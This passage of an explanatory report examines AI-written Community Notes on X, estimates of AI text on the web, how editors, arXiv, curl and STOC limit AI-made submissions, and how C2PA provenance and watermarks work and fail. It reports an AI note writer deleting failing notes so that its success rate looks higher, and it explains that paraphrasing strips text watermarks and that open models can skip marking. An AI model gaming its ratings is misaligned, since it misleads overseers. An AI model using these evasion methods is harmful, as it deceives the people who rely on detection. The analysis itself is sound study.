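In February 2026 X introduced a third kind of note that combines the two, called collaborative notes. Its AI model Grok drafts these notes, then revises them as contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written by early May, on 10,600 posts.

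| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes | Collaborative notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: published, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| R Street: published, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| R Street: helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% | – |
| De and colleagues: published, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The choice of posts probably explains most of the disagreement between the first two rows. People can write notes on anything, including posts that hardly anyone will see or rate. AI writers mostly work on posts that users have asked somebody to check. Li and Bakker compared human and AI notes on such posts, where the human notes did twice as well as human notes in general.

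R Street's human total also includes notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which AI writers cannot submit. These make up 17.6% of human notes. Even if none of them counted as helpful, excluding them would raise the human rate only to 10.9%, so they explain little of the gap.

The verdict measure removes the effect of having too few raters, but it leaves out about four-fifths of all notes. It can also overstate the success of a writer that deletes its failing notes. The AI writer that Miller and colleagues describe checks its ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, often before they can receive a negative verdict. If some writers were already doing this during the period R Street studied, part of their 88.8% came from these deletions.

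In both studies, raters often complained that AI notes were unnecessary. In R Street's data, half of the unfavourable ratings of AI notes included this complaint, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke. In Li and Bakker's study, raters found AI notes better sourced and less argumentative than human ones, but more often unnecessary.

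All these measures are based on what raters liked, not on expert checks of whether the notes were true. A rater who sees a neutral tone and three links to news agencies may not open the links. Li and colleagues had identified this risk, and it is greater for a writer trained on past ratings.

Collaborative notes did worst, although feedback improved them, and both the best and the final versions scored higher than the first drafts. Grok acted on more than a third of criticisms of its sources but only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. The notes did poorly because they had too few raters. Half had five or fewer, and each revision counted as a new note that had to collect its own ratings. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Some contributors may not want to help an AI model, as nearly 5% of the suggestions objected to using AI at all.

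The 1.8% figure is also partly due to which posts get collaborative notes. More than three-quarters of these posts had no other proposed note, so they may have been harder to check or less interesting to raters. Without a collaborative note, those posts would usually have had none.

### Whether people will stay

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online. From September to March, the AI share had averaged 14%. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes showed how much people valued them.

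X's own software now accounts for much of this. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that their Community Writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Community Writer must follow the same rules as outside AI writers and gets its posts through the same channel. Miller and colleagues don't say whether its accounts were among Indicator's eight, but some probably were, given its share a month later.

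The figures strongly suggest that AI writers help Community Notes cover more posts. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, before AI writers arrived. On 42% of the posts with a visible note in June, only AI writers had proposed a note. The Community Writer also produced 52% of visible notes with only 22% of all ratings, because it tries to predict which notes will succeed and drops those it expects to fail. This saves raters' time, which is the scarcest resource in the system.

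Human writers on Community Notes have become less likely to keep contributing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The work also depends heavily on a few people, since 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024.

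This decline began before AI writers joined, so they can't have started it. They hadn't visibly sped it up by March 2026 either, because R Street found that people were still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. There have been signs of pressure since then. If the Community Writer still had 52% of visible notes in September, everyone else combined was producing about 11% fewer than a year earlier.

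People may give up if their notes are never published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing new authors whose first note scored just above 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below. The two groups should have been about equally good at writing notes, but X had published far more of the first group's. Having a first note published raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 23, so publication may make no difference. An earlier version of the analysis, which Indicator reported in 2025, found a clearer effect of 5%. When a fault in May 2025 stopped X from displaying any notes, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level, so most people evidently kept contributing, at least for a short time.

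Losing raters would be worse than losing writers. AI accounts cannot rate notes, so every note they write needs approval from people in opposing camps before it is published. Many of those people also write notes, and may stop doing both. If the remaining raters are fewer and more partisan, the algorithm will find less agreement and a small organised group will have more influence. None of these studies has measured whether raters are leaving because of AI.

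Fewer human writers would also leave gaps in what the system covers. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a visible note had no note proposed by an AI writer. Miller and colleagues say that human notes do especially well on fast-moving subjects and those that require understanding context. Thousands of people also provide more of the useful duplication Karl Deutsch had in mind than eight accounts that use similar models and search the same web.

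AI and human writers also share some of their sources. In Li and Bakker's sample, about 7% of AI notes and nearly 8% of human ones cited Wikipedia. If a Wikipedia editor has relied on one of the 2,187 AI-generated news sites, an error could pass from the site into an article and then into a note. Raters would see a link to Wikipedia and would have to follow the article's footnote to find out where the claim came from.

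## The volume of AI-made content since 2022 and limits on submissions

AI-generated news sites like those in Wikipedia's footnotes are a small part of the web's synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by an AI model. The best estimates of how much of the web is synthetic cover only text and range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

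### How much of the web AI writes

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analyzed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies the public web about once a month. The study used Open Pangram, a detector that scores writing from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, which the study treated as a significant sign of AI writing or editing.

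Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages published since then, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, so the 35% is based on at most 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the sample. It probably gives too much weight to blogs and news sites, which usually date what they publish.

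*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of about 35%, but for new websites. The researchers, from Stanford University, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, sampled pages that the Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran an AI-text detector on the longest paragraph of each. By the end of that period, the detector classed about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

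Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* has the highest figure. It covers only English articles and lists with a publication date, and counts one as AI-made if AI wrote more than half of it. AI produced 49.6% of new articles in early 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, suggests that the share levelled off because AI articles do badly in search. That conclusion suits its business, since it sells an alternative to such articles. However, Graphite used three detectors and published their error rates, which were mostly below 2%.

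The largest study used the same archive and detector as Pew but reached a much higher figure. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For pages entirely in English, they estimate 33%, more than three times Pew's figure. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about two-fifths of the archive, while Pew describes no such minimum. They also corrected for the detector's mistakes.

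Correcting for a detector's errors can change the estimated share of AI-made pages. Suppose a detector catches 70% of AI-made pages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 25% of a sample. If p is the true share, then 0.70p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.25, so p is about 31%. If the detector actually catches 90% of AI-made pages, p is only about 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, and the catch rate from texts of known origin. Their estimate of the catch rate is less reliable because those texts came from models from 2025 or earlier.

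*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites instead, by testing 15 pages from each. It found that 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The paper treats this as a minimum because the free detector it used often fails on newer models, and missed every test site made for the study with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector did much better on new AI-built sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one.

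| Study | What it sampled | What counted as AI-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages from the same sample, published since ChatGPT | The same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | Any AI writing or editing, after correction | 24% |
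| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | AI wrote more than half | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Sites with at least 15 pages of English prose, January to July 2026 | Most of the site's prose | 21% |

All these studies except *DeGenTWeb* used one of Pangram's detectors, alone or with others. Their results therefore support each other less than they seem to, because they may share the same errors. Researchers need detectors because most AI text carries no mark of its origin.

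Graphite found that AI's share of new articles stayed level from early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues found that its share of the whole web began to grow faster at about that time, by 8.1 percentage points a year instead of 4.6. These results can both be right, because if AI writes half of all new articles, its share of the whole web will keep rising as those articles accumulate beside older pages. A level share of new articles doesn't easily explain faster growth, though, so AI text is probably still becoming more common on other kinds of page, such as small-business sites. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the sites that attract the fewest important links, a group that includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

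### What search engines and chatbots select

AI text is less common on the sites people are most likely to come across. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, the link-based score that Google introduced. In the highest group, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest. Since 2019, the highest group has had about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, so Brin and Page's random surfer would spend about 30% of the time there.

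Readers find articles mostly through search engines and, increasingly, chatbots. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases, collected in June 2025. AI had generated 14% of the articles, but only 7% of those in first place. It had generated 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated. Correcting for that would lower the overall shares to about 10% for Google and 14% for the chatbots.

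Independent researchers He and Govindan found a similar share on Bing. They ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. Nearly two-thirds of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20. But Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. Google may be better at demoting AI text, or the difference may come from counting sites instead of articles.

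In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and tested whether AI had generated the pages the chatbots cited. It had generated about 16% of the pages overall, with shares of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Graphite's figures for Perplexity and ChatGPT were about twice as high, probably in part because Graphite counted only articles. The chatbots in *Synthetic Sources?* also cited many government pages, and they cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

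The true shares may be higher than Allaham and Diakopoulos report, because in their test the detector missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-run. None of these studies measured how many people opened the pages. A list of sites can count a site that appears once in 20th place the same as one that appears first in a thousand searches.

### Accuracy, variety and tone

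In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, most US adults said that AI text was making the web less accurate and more uniform. The researchers then compared each month's share of AI text with measures of that month's pages. They found no significant link between AI text and either factual errors or uniform style. In months with more AI text, however, pages covered a narrower range of meaning, and more of them were positive in tone. Two AI pages were on average 33% more similar in meaning than two human ones, and AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

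To measure accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from a page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence. A claim counted as an error only if the evidence contradicted it. If an AI model invents a detail about an obscure firm, a checker may find nothing about it and mark it "not enough evidence". Such inventions are a typical failing of AI text, but they don't raise the error rate.

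The comparison also had only 33 monthly points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. This weakens the finding of no significant link, but it doesn't support the claim that AI has made the web less accurate. Other things about the web also changed over those 33 months, and they could explain the two positive findings.

The measure of style was also crude, since it compared which three-character sequences appeared near the start of each page. Pew's researchers instead counted particular writing habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. They found that dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though they were still rare. Some habits of AI writing have clearly spread, whether or not the web as a whole has become more uniform.

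### What happened to the cover letter

Galdin and Silbert tested whether good writing still signalled effort by studying Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and workers reply with written proposals. They used an AI model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to its job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with well-tailored proposals before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards.

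Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and simulated it with written proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe a simulated extreme, while the fall in what employers would pay for tailoring comes from actual hiring.

In a second study of Freelancer.com, Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye examined an AI tool that drafted cover letters for workers. Workers with the tool sent better-tailored letters and heard back from more employers. But once the tool was available, the link between tailoring and hearing back became about half as strong, and employers relied more on workers' previous jobs on the site. This helps employers avoid being misled by polished letters, but capable newcomers have no previous jobs to show, and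 a good letter now does less to make up for that.

### Editors, moderators and bug hunters

An editor who invites submissions has to look at what arrives, even though an employer can skip cover letters. *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, paid 12 cents a word and considered stories from anyone. By 20 February 2023, it had received about 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions that day. Clarke said the machine-written stories were very bad and blamed the influx on people who promoted AI writing as an easy way to make money. The magazine reopened submissions in March with a software filter, and Clarke has kept how it works secret so that senders can't adapt to it.

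A reading fee would be a simpler barrier. Suppose a story earns $600 and the fee is $3. A machine-written story with one chance in 10,000 of acceptance would earn 6 cents on average, so the sender won't pay the fee. A good writer with one chance in 100 would earn $6 on average, which is still more than the fee. But $3 is a lot of money in some countries, and some writers have no way to pay a foreign magazine. Clarke rejected fees for such reasons, and also decided against accepting work only from writers he already knew.

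Amazon doesn't judge the quality of the books that people publish through its Kindle service, so when too many appear, its customers spend more time sorting through them than Amazon does. In September 2023 it limited each account to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 a year, which hardly any human author could write, so the rule stops only the crudest mass production. Amazon also makes exceptions on request. It asks publishers whether AI generated a book's text or images, but doesn't tell shoppers the answer.

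arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month by 2025, and the moderators found that many were little more than annotated lists of references. Since October 2025 the section has taken review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. Like Wikipedia's rule for deleting unreviewed AI pages, this saves volunteers from having to argue about each text on its merits. It also passes the work to journals and conferences that have floods of their own, and it delays authors who have something timely to say.

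In January 2026 arXiv tightened its rules for new submitters. A university email address had been enough to qualify many of them, but they now also need an earlier paper on arXiv or a personal endorsement from an established author. A student in a well-known research group can easily get an endorsement, but someone working alone may have to write to strangers, who are receiving more such requests and have little reason to answer.

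The volunteers behind curl, a free program for transferring data, reduced the incentive to submit worthless reports. From 2019 they paid people who reported security flaws. By mid-2025, according to the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, about a fifth of reports were AI-generated junk and about one in 20 described a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour on each report, finding one real flaw takes about 60 hours of work.

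The curl project stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026. This removed the reward for sending junk, but also the reward for honest research. Some of the best reports had come from people using AI. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl. Stenberg reported in the spring of 2026 that the junk had largely dried up, but that good reports, many of them made with AI, were arriving faster than before. Ending the payments seems to have raised the share of reports that were genuine, although AI tools were also improving at the time, but it did not reduce the volunteers' workload.

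### The STOC 2027 experiment

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, where conferences select papers much as journals do in other fields. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out why the conference changed its rules for 2027. It says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that advance or solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem, don't know why anyone studies it, and couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The organisers also expected many more mediocre papers from people who don't know STOC's standards.

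Rejecting everything that AI produced would mean rejecting some good work. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors use AI as long as they disclose any substantial use.

The new rules limit each author to five papers. Anyone with more has to choose the best, which they can do better than a reviewer who is new to the work. But the limit doesn't stop a thousand newcomers from sending one paper each, even though authors unfamiliar with the field were one of the organisers' main worries. The limit is hardest on large research groups. A professor who has worked with eight students on eight papers can be listed as an author on only five, so three students must submit without their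 supervisor, wait, or ask for an exception.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. A newcomer with two good papers therefore has to hold one back, even though an established author can submit 15 weak ones. According to STOC, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

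STOC also requires authors to give their names and posts every submission publicly, so a careless paper can damage its authors' reputations even if the committee rejects it. That risk deters researchers who have a reputation to protect, but someone who wants one line on a CV and doesn't plan to stay in the field has much less to lose. Public posting also lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality, and knowing the authors' names makes it easier for the committee to find reviewers with no personal connection to them.

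Naming authors can bias reviewers. In an experiment at a 2017 computer science conference, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin showed the authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies. This is likely to disadvantage unknown authors with good papers, as it did John Waterston when the Royal Society's referees rejected his work on gases.

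The most unusual rule requires each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the result and the main ideas of the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

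A video is a fairly good sign that an author understands a proof. Someone who has spent a year on the proof can explain it after an afternoon's preparation, while someone who got it from an AI model last week has to learn it first. But a chatbot can also write a script, which someone can read aloud in half an hour with very little understanding. STOC's authors also face no questions until the conference, after the committee has accepted their papers, whereas the bishops who doubted that John Marbeck had compiled his concordance tested him by giving him new words to look up.

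The rule also puts some capable authors at a disadvantage. The instructions say production quality won't count, but a reviewer may still mistake hesitant English, a stammer or nerves for poor understanding. An author who can't speak on camera has to ask the committee's chair for an exception and justify it.

Shortly after the deadline on 2 November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers. Each of the previous two conferences had received about 800, and the organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with about 24 if there were 800 papers. Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours.

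Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so these numbers don't show that the rules failed. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% for their 2027 editions. Submissions to STOC more than doubled, but its deadline fell during a period of fast progress in AI mathematics, when each additional month gave authors better tools. The number under review may have fallen since, because a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, and the talks in June will show whether the authors it chose can answer questions.

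FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, has to plan its 2027 edition before then. In *FOCS community survey*, open until 4 January, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain priorities. The options include selecting the top papers, spreading results, exchanging ideas informally and introducing young researchers to the field.

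## Signed provenance and watermarks: how they work and how they break

People who use software to count AI text on the web have to guess where each page came from, and so does an editor with a suspicious manuscript. They wouldn't have to if every item carried a reliable record of its origin. One way to provide this is to attach a signed record to the file. Another is to put a watermark in the content itself, which is a hidden pattern that software can later recognise. The watermark may survive even if the signed record is removed.

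The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021, publishes the main standard for signed records. C2PA calls each record a manifest, and apps label it Content Credentials. The standard covers photographs, video, audio and some kinds of document.

### One photograph from camera to viewer

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera's software first writes statements about the picture, called assertions. These can include the camera model, the time and place, and a statement that the picture came from a camera and not from an AI model.

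The software then computes a hash, a short code that serves as the file's fingerprint. A common method, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into 64 letters and digits. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of the photograph changes its hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

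Next, the software lists the assertions and the hash in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The arithmetic works like the toy signatures used earlier to illustrate personhood credentials. If somebody changes the claim, the signature fails the check, and only someone with the private key can make a new one that passes.

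C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines the manifest as the assertions, the claim and the signature bound together. The camera normally stores the manifest inside the picture file.

A public key doesn't show whose it is, so the camera also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that the key belongs to a particular kind of product. Secure websites use the same type of certificate. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates viewers' software should accept. Because certificates expire, the camera or a connected service can also send the hash to a time-stamping authority, which signs it together with the time. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, software can then confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the camera used it. Canon (2026) announced a system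 for news organisations that issues certificates and applies time-stamps for two of its cameras.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The editing program computes a new hash and signs a new manifest, which lists the original photograph as an ingredient and includes its old manifest. The original pixels are usually no longer in the file, so viewers can't check the old hash. They have to rely on the result the editing program recorded when it checked the hash on opening the picture.

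When a reader opens the published picture in an app that supports the standard, the app makes three checks:

1. It computes the file's hash again and compares it with the one in the newest manifest.
2. It uses the public key to check the signature.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list and was valid at the time of signing.

If the editor had used a program that doesn't support C2PA, the hash would no longer match the picture. A colleague could then sign the cropped picture again in a program that does support C2PA. According to C2PA's explainer, whoever does this implicitly vouches for the crop, even though the manifest doesn't mention it.

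### What a valid manifest proves

If all the checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer is often a product, such as a camera model or an editing program, because the core standard leaves out the names of people and organisations.

The checks don't show that the assertions are accurate, that the scene was real or that the caption is true. Suppose somebody photographs a high-quality screen showing an AI-made picture of a flood. The camera correctly records that it took a photograph at three o'clock on Tuesday, and every check succeeds. Some cameras can also record depth, which helps to tell a street from a flat screen but can't expose a staged scene. A signature also doesn't stop anyone from posting a genuine picture of an old flood as if it happened yesterday. The signed date would reveal this, but only to readers who look at it.

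C2PA's explainer says that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". The Royal Society printed a similar disclaimer in its journal for two centuries, and readers still treated publication there as a sign of quality. Readers may treat a badge on a photograph the same way.

An accurate manifest can also mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture, but if an app shows only an "AI" label, people may dismiss the whole scene as fake. The study recommends showing a small copy of the original and marking the altered area, so that viewers can judge whether the change matters.

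### Hiding a mark in a picture

A simple image watermark uses a secret key to divide a picture's pixels at random into two equal groups. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, it brightens every pixel in one group by 1 and darkens every pixel in the other by 1. Nobody can see the change, but software with the key can compare the average brightness of the two groups, which should now differ by about 2.

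In a picture of a million pixels whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50, chance alone would make the two averages differ by only about 0.1. A difference of 2 is twenty times as large, so the mark is almost certainly there. To anyone without the key, the changes look like faint noise.

Cropping or resizing the picture would defeat this simple detector, because it could no longer match pixels to their groups. Modern watermarks can survive many such changes and can also carry a short number, though they hold much less data than a manifest. Detection is probabilistic, so detectors sometimes miss a mark or report one that isn't there.

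The owner of a watermark also has to decide who may use the detector. If only the owner's staff can use it, the public has to trust the results they report. If anyone can use it, attackers can study the results to learn how to remove or imitate the mark. Young and colleagues suggest using several watermarks or separate keys before opening a detector to the public.

### Hiding a mark in text

C2PA manifests can accompany text in a PDF or an Office document. Copying a paragraph into an email loses the manifest but keeps any watermark in the choice of words.

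John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known watermarking method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and gives each possible next word a score that determines how likely it is to be chosen. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which uses the method, describes how software combines a secret key with the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green words. The lists change at every step, so a word may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

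Somebody with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test as follows:

z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

- G is the number of green words in the text.
- m is the total number of words.
- γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.
- z shows how far the count exceeds what chance would produce, measured in standard deviations.

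Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, the text has 140 green words, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4 standard deviations, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. At that rate, a university that tested a million essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 30.

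| Text | Green words expected by chance | Green words counted | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 marked words | 100 | 140 | 5.7 |
| 50 marked words | 25 | 35 | 2.8 |
| 200 marked words, one in ten replaced | 100 | 132 | 4.5 |
| 200 marked words, half replaced | 100 | 110 | 1.4 |

The 50-word text has the same share of green words as the 200-word one, but it doesn't reach the threshold because a surplus of 10 words could too easily be luck. The last two rows assume that someone replaces words at random and that each list depends only on the word before. A new word is green only half the time, and it also changes the list for the following word, so the mark survives only where a word and the one before it are both unchanged. If someone replaces half the words, only about a quarter of the positions still carry the mark.

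The mark is also weak where the model has little choice. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is green. Adding 2 to its score raises its chance from 50% to 88%. But after "the United States of", the model might give "America" a 99.9% chance. Even if "America" is red and every other word is green, the same boost only lowers that to about 99.3%.

Computer code is full of such predictable steps. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested Google's SynthID-Text, which marks word choices by a different method. Detection improved with length for prose but stayed close to chance for code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark.

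Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark almost completely. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a detector found SynthID's mark in 59 texts, and paraphrasing erased it from 58 of them. The sample was small, and the detector had recognised only 20% of the SynthID texts even before paraphrasing. The paper also cites a 2025 result in which SynthID's detector still caught about half of the marked texts after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. In either case, someone who wants to hide the use of AI has a good chance of succeeding. Text watermarks are better suited to catching long passages that people paste in unchanged, such as the unreviewed articles that Wikipedia's administrators delete.

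The same paper reports a false-positive rate of 5.4% for SynthID in its tests, far above the three in 100,000 that the simple theory predicts for Kirchenbauer's method. A university that acted on such results would accuse about one in 18 honest students.

### Finding a manifest that has come off

A screenshot doesn't include the original picture's manifest, and many websites discard manifests when people upload files. An image watermark can lead back to a lost manifest if the signer has kept a copy in an online database, listed under the number hidden in the watermark. The reader's app reads the number, fetches the manifest and compares the hashes. C2PA uses the term "durable Content Credentials" for a manifest combined with a hidden link to it.

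If the hashes match, Young and colleagues consider the result as reliable as a manifest that stayed attached to the picture. But websites often compress or resize pictures, and then the hashes don't match. In that case the app has a record that probably belongs to the picture, but it can't rule out a meaningful alteration.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and soft hashes. Only 20 gave high confidence, and each depended on matching an exact hash. The researchers recommend that apps show the public only the high-confidence results and leave the uncertain ones to investigators. This keeps precision high but lowers recall, since readers won't see many correct records.

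Resizing or compressing a picture changes its soft hash only slightly, so an app can use the hash to look up the picture in a database even if it has no watermark. However, different pictures can have the same soft hash, and a small but important edit may leave the hash unchanged. A person therefore has to check the match, which is practical for a court case but not for every picture in a social media feed.

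### Nikon withdraws its certificates

A forger doesn't need to break the cryptography behind Content Credentials if a trusted device will sign a picture it shouldn't. C2PA's *FAQs* state that faking the credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which is infeasible today, but this is true only of forging a signature from scratch.

In August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6III camera that added C2PA signing to a Nikon product for the first time. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a fault that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken. He later had the camera sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

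Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the cameras. It told customers they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of provenance. This affected honest photographers too, because nobody could tell from a signature whether the camera had signed a real scene or a planted image.

Revoking the certificates did not immediately stop the forgeries from passing verification. According to PetaPixel, the available verification tools checked for revoked certificates only if the user changed a setting. Horshack's images failed once the tools ran that check, and he asked the developers of one tool to make it the default. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

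Time-stamps are little help with a fault like this. They are meant to keep old signatures valid after a certificate ends, but a forged signature made before Nikon revoked its certificates was also made while those certificates were valid.

Nikon has taken much longer to repair the service than it took to withdraw it. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). When Nikon updated the camera's software in October, the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) included fixes for exposure and autofocus but none for C2PA.

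### How far to trust a device

C2PA opened a conformance programme in 2025 to check products before they receive certificates. Its rules define what a product must do to protect its keys, and its public list shows which products have qualified. The programme began with two security levels, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names Google's Pixel 10 phone as the first device to reach the higher level. Each product's certificate includes its level, so an app could show a reader how well protected the signing device was.

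In the first phase, however, makers declared for themselves that they met the requirements. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that C2PA chose this because audits are complex and it wanted to start quickly. This leaves an important weakness, because a maker can honestly declare that a product complies without knowing that it has a fault like Nikon's.

Some devices are also much easier to secure than others. A company that signs pictures in its own data centre controls the software and the keys. Modern phones can protect a signing program from other apps and report whether anyone has altered it. But the owner of an ordinary computer can usually change any program on it, including one that signs manifests. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional cameras and recorders without an internet connection can't give high confidence either, unless they have specially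 protected hardware.

This is a serious limitation, because some of the most important pictures come from people without good equipment or a connection. A person who films an atrocity on a cheap phone may have no manifest, or only one with a low security level. Young and colleagues want secure devices to be more widely available, and suggest that apps explain low security levels to viewers instead of hiding the record.

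### Removed marks, forged marks and unmarked models

A manifest is easy to remove but hard to forge, as long as the signing device works properly. A good image watermark is harder to remove by accident, but skilled attackers can remove it. Young and colleagues cite research that did so almost perfectly with little loss of image quality. Attackers can also forge a watermark by adding an AI company's mark to a genuine photograph. This could make true evidence look synthetic, which may be more useful to a guilty official than making a fake look real.

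Many AI models add no manifest or watermark. People who download an open model can run it on their own computers and change its software to skip any step that adds one. The developers can't restore that step in copies that others have already downloaded.

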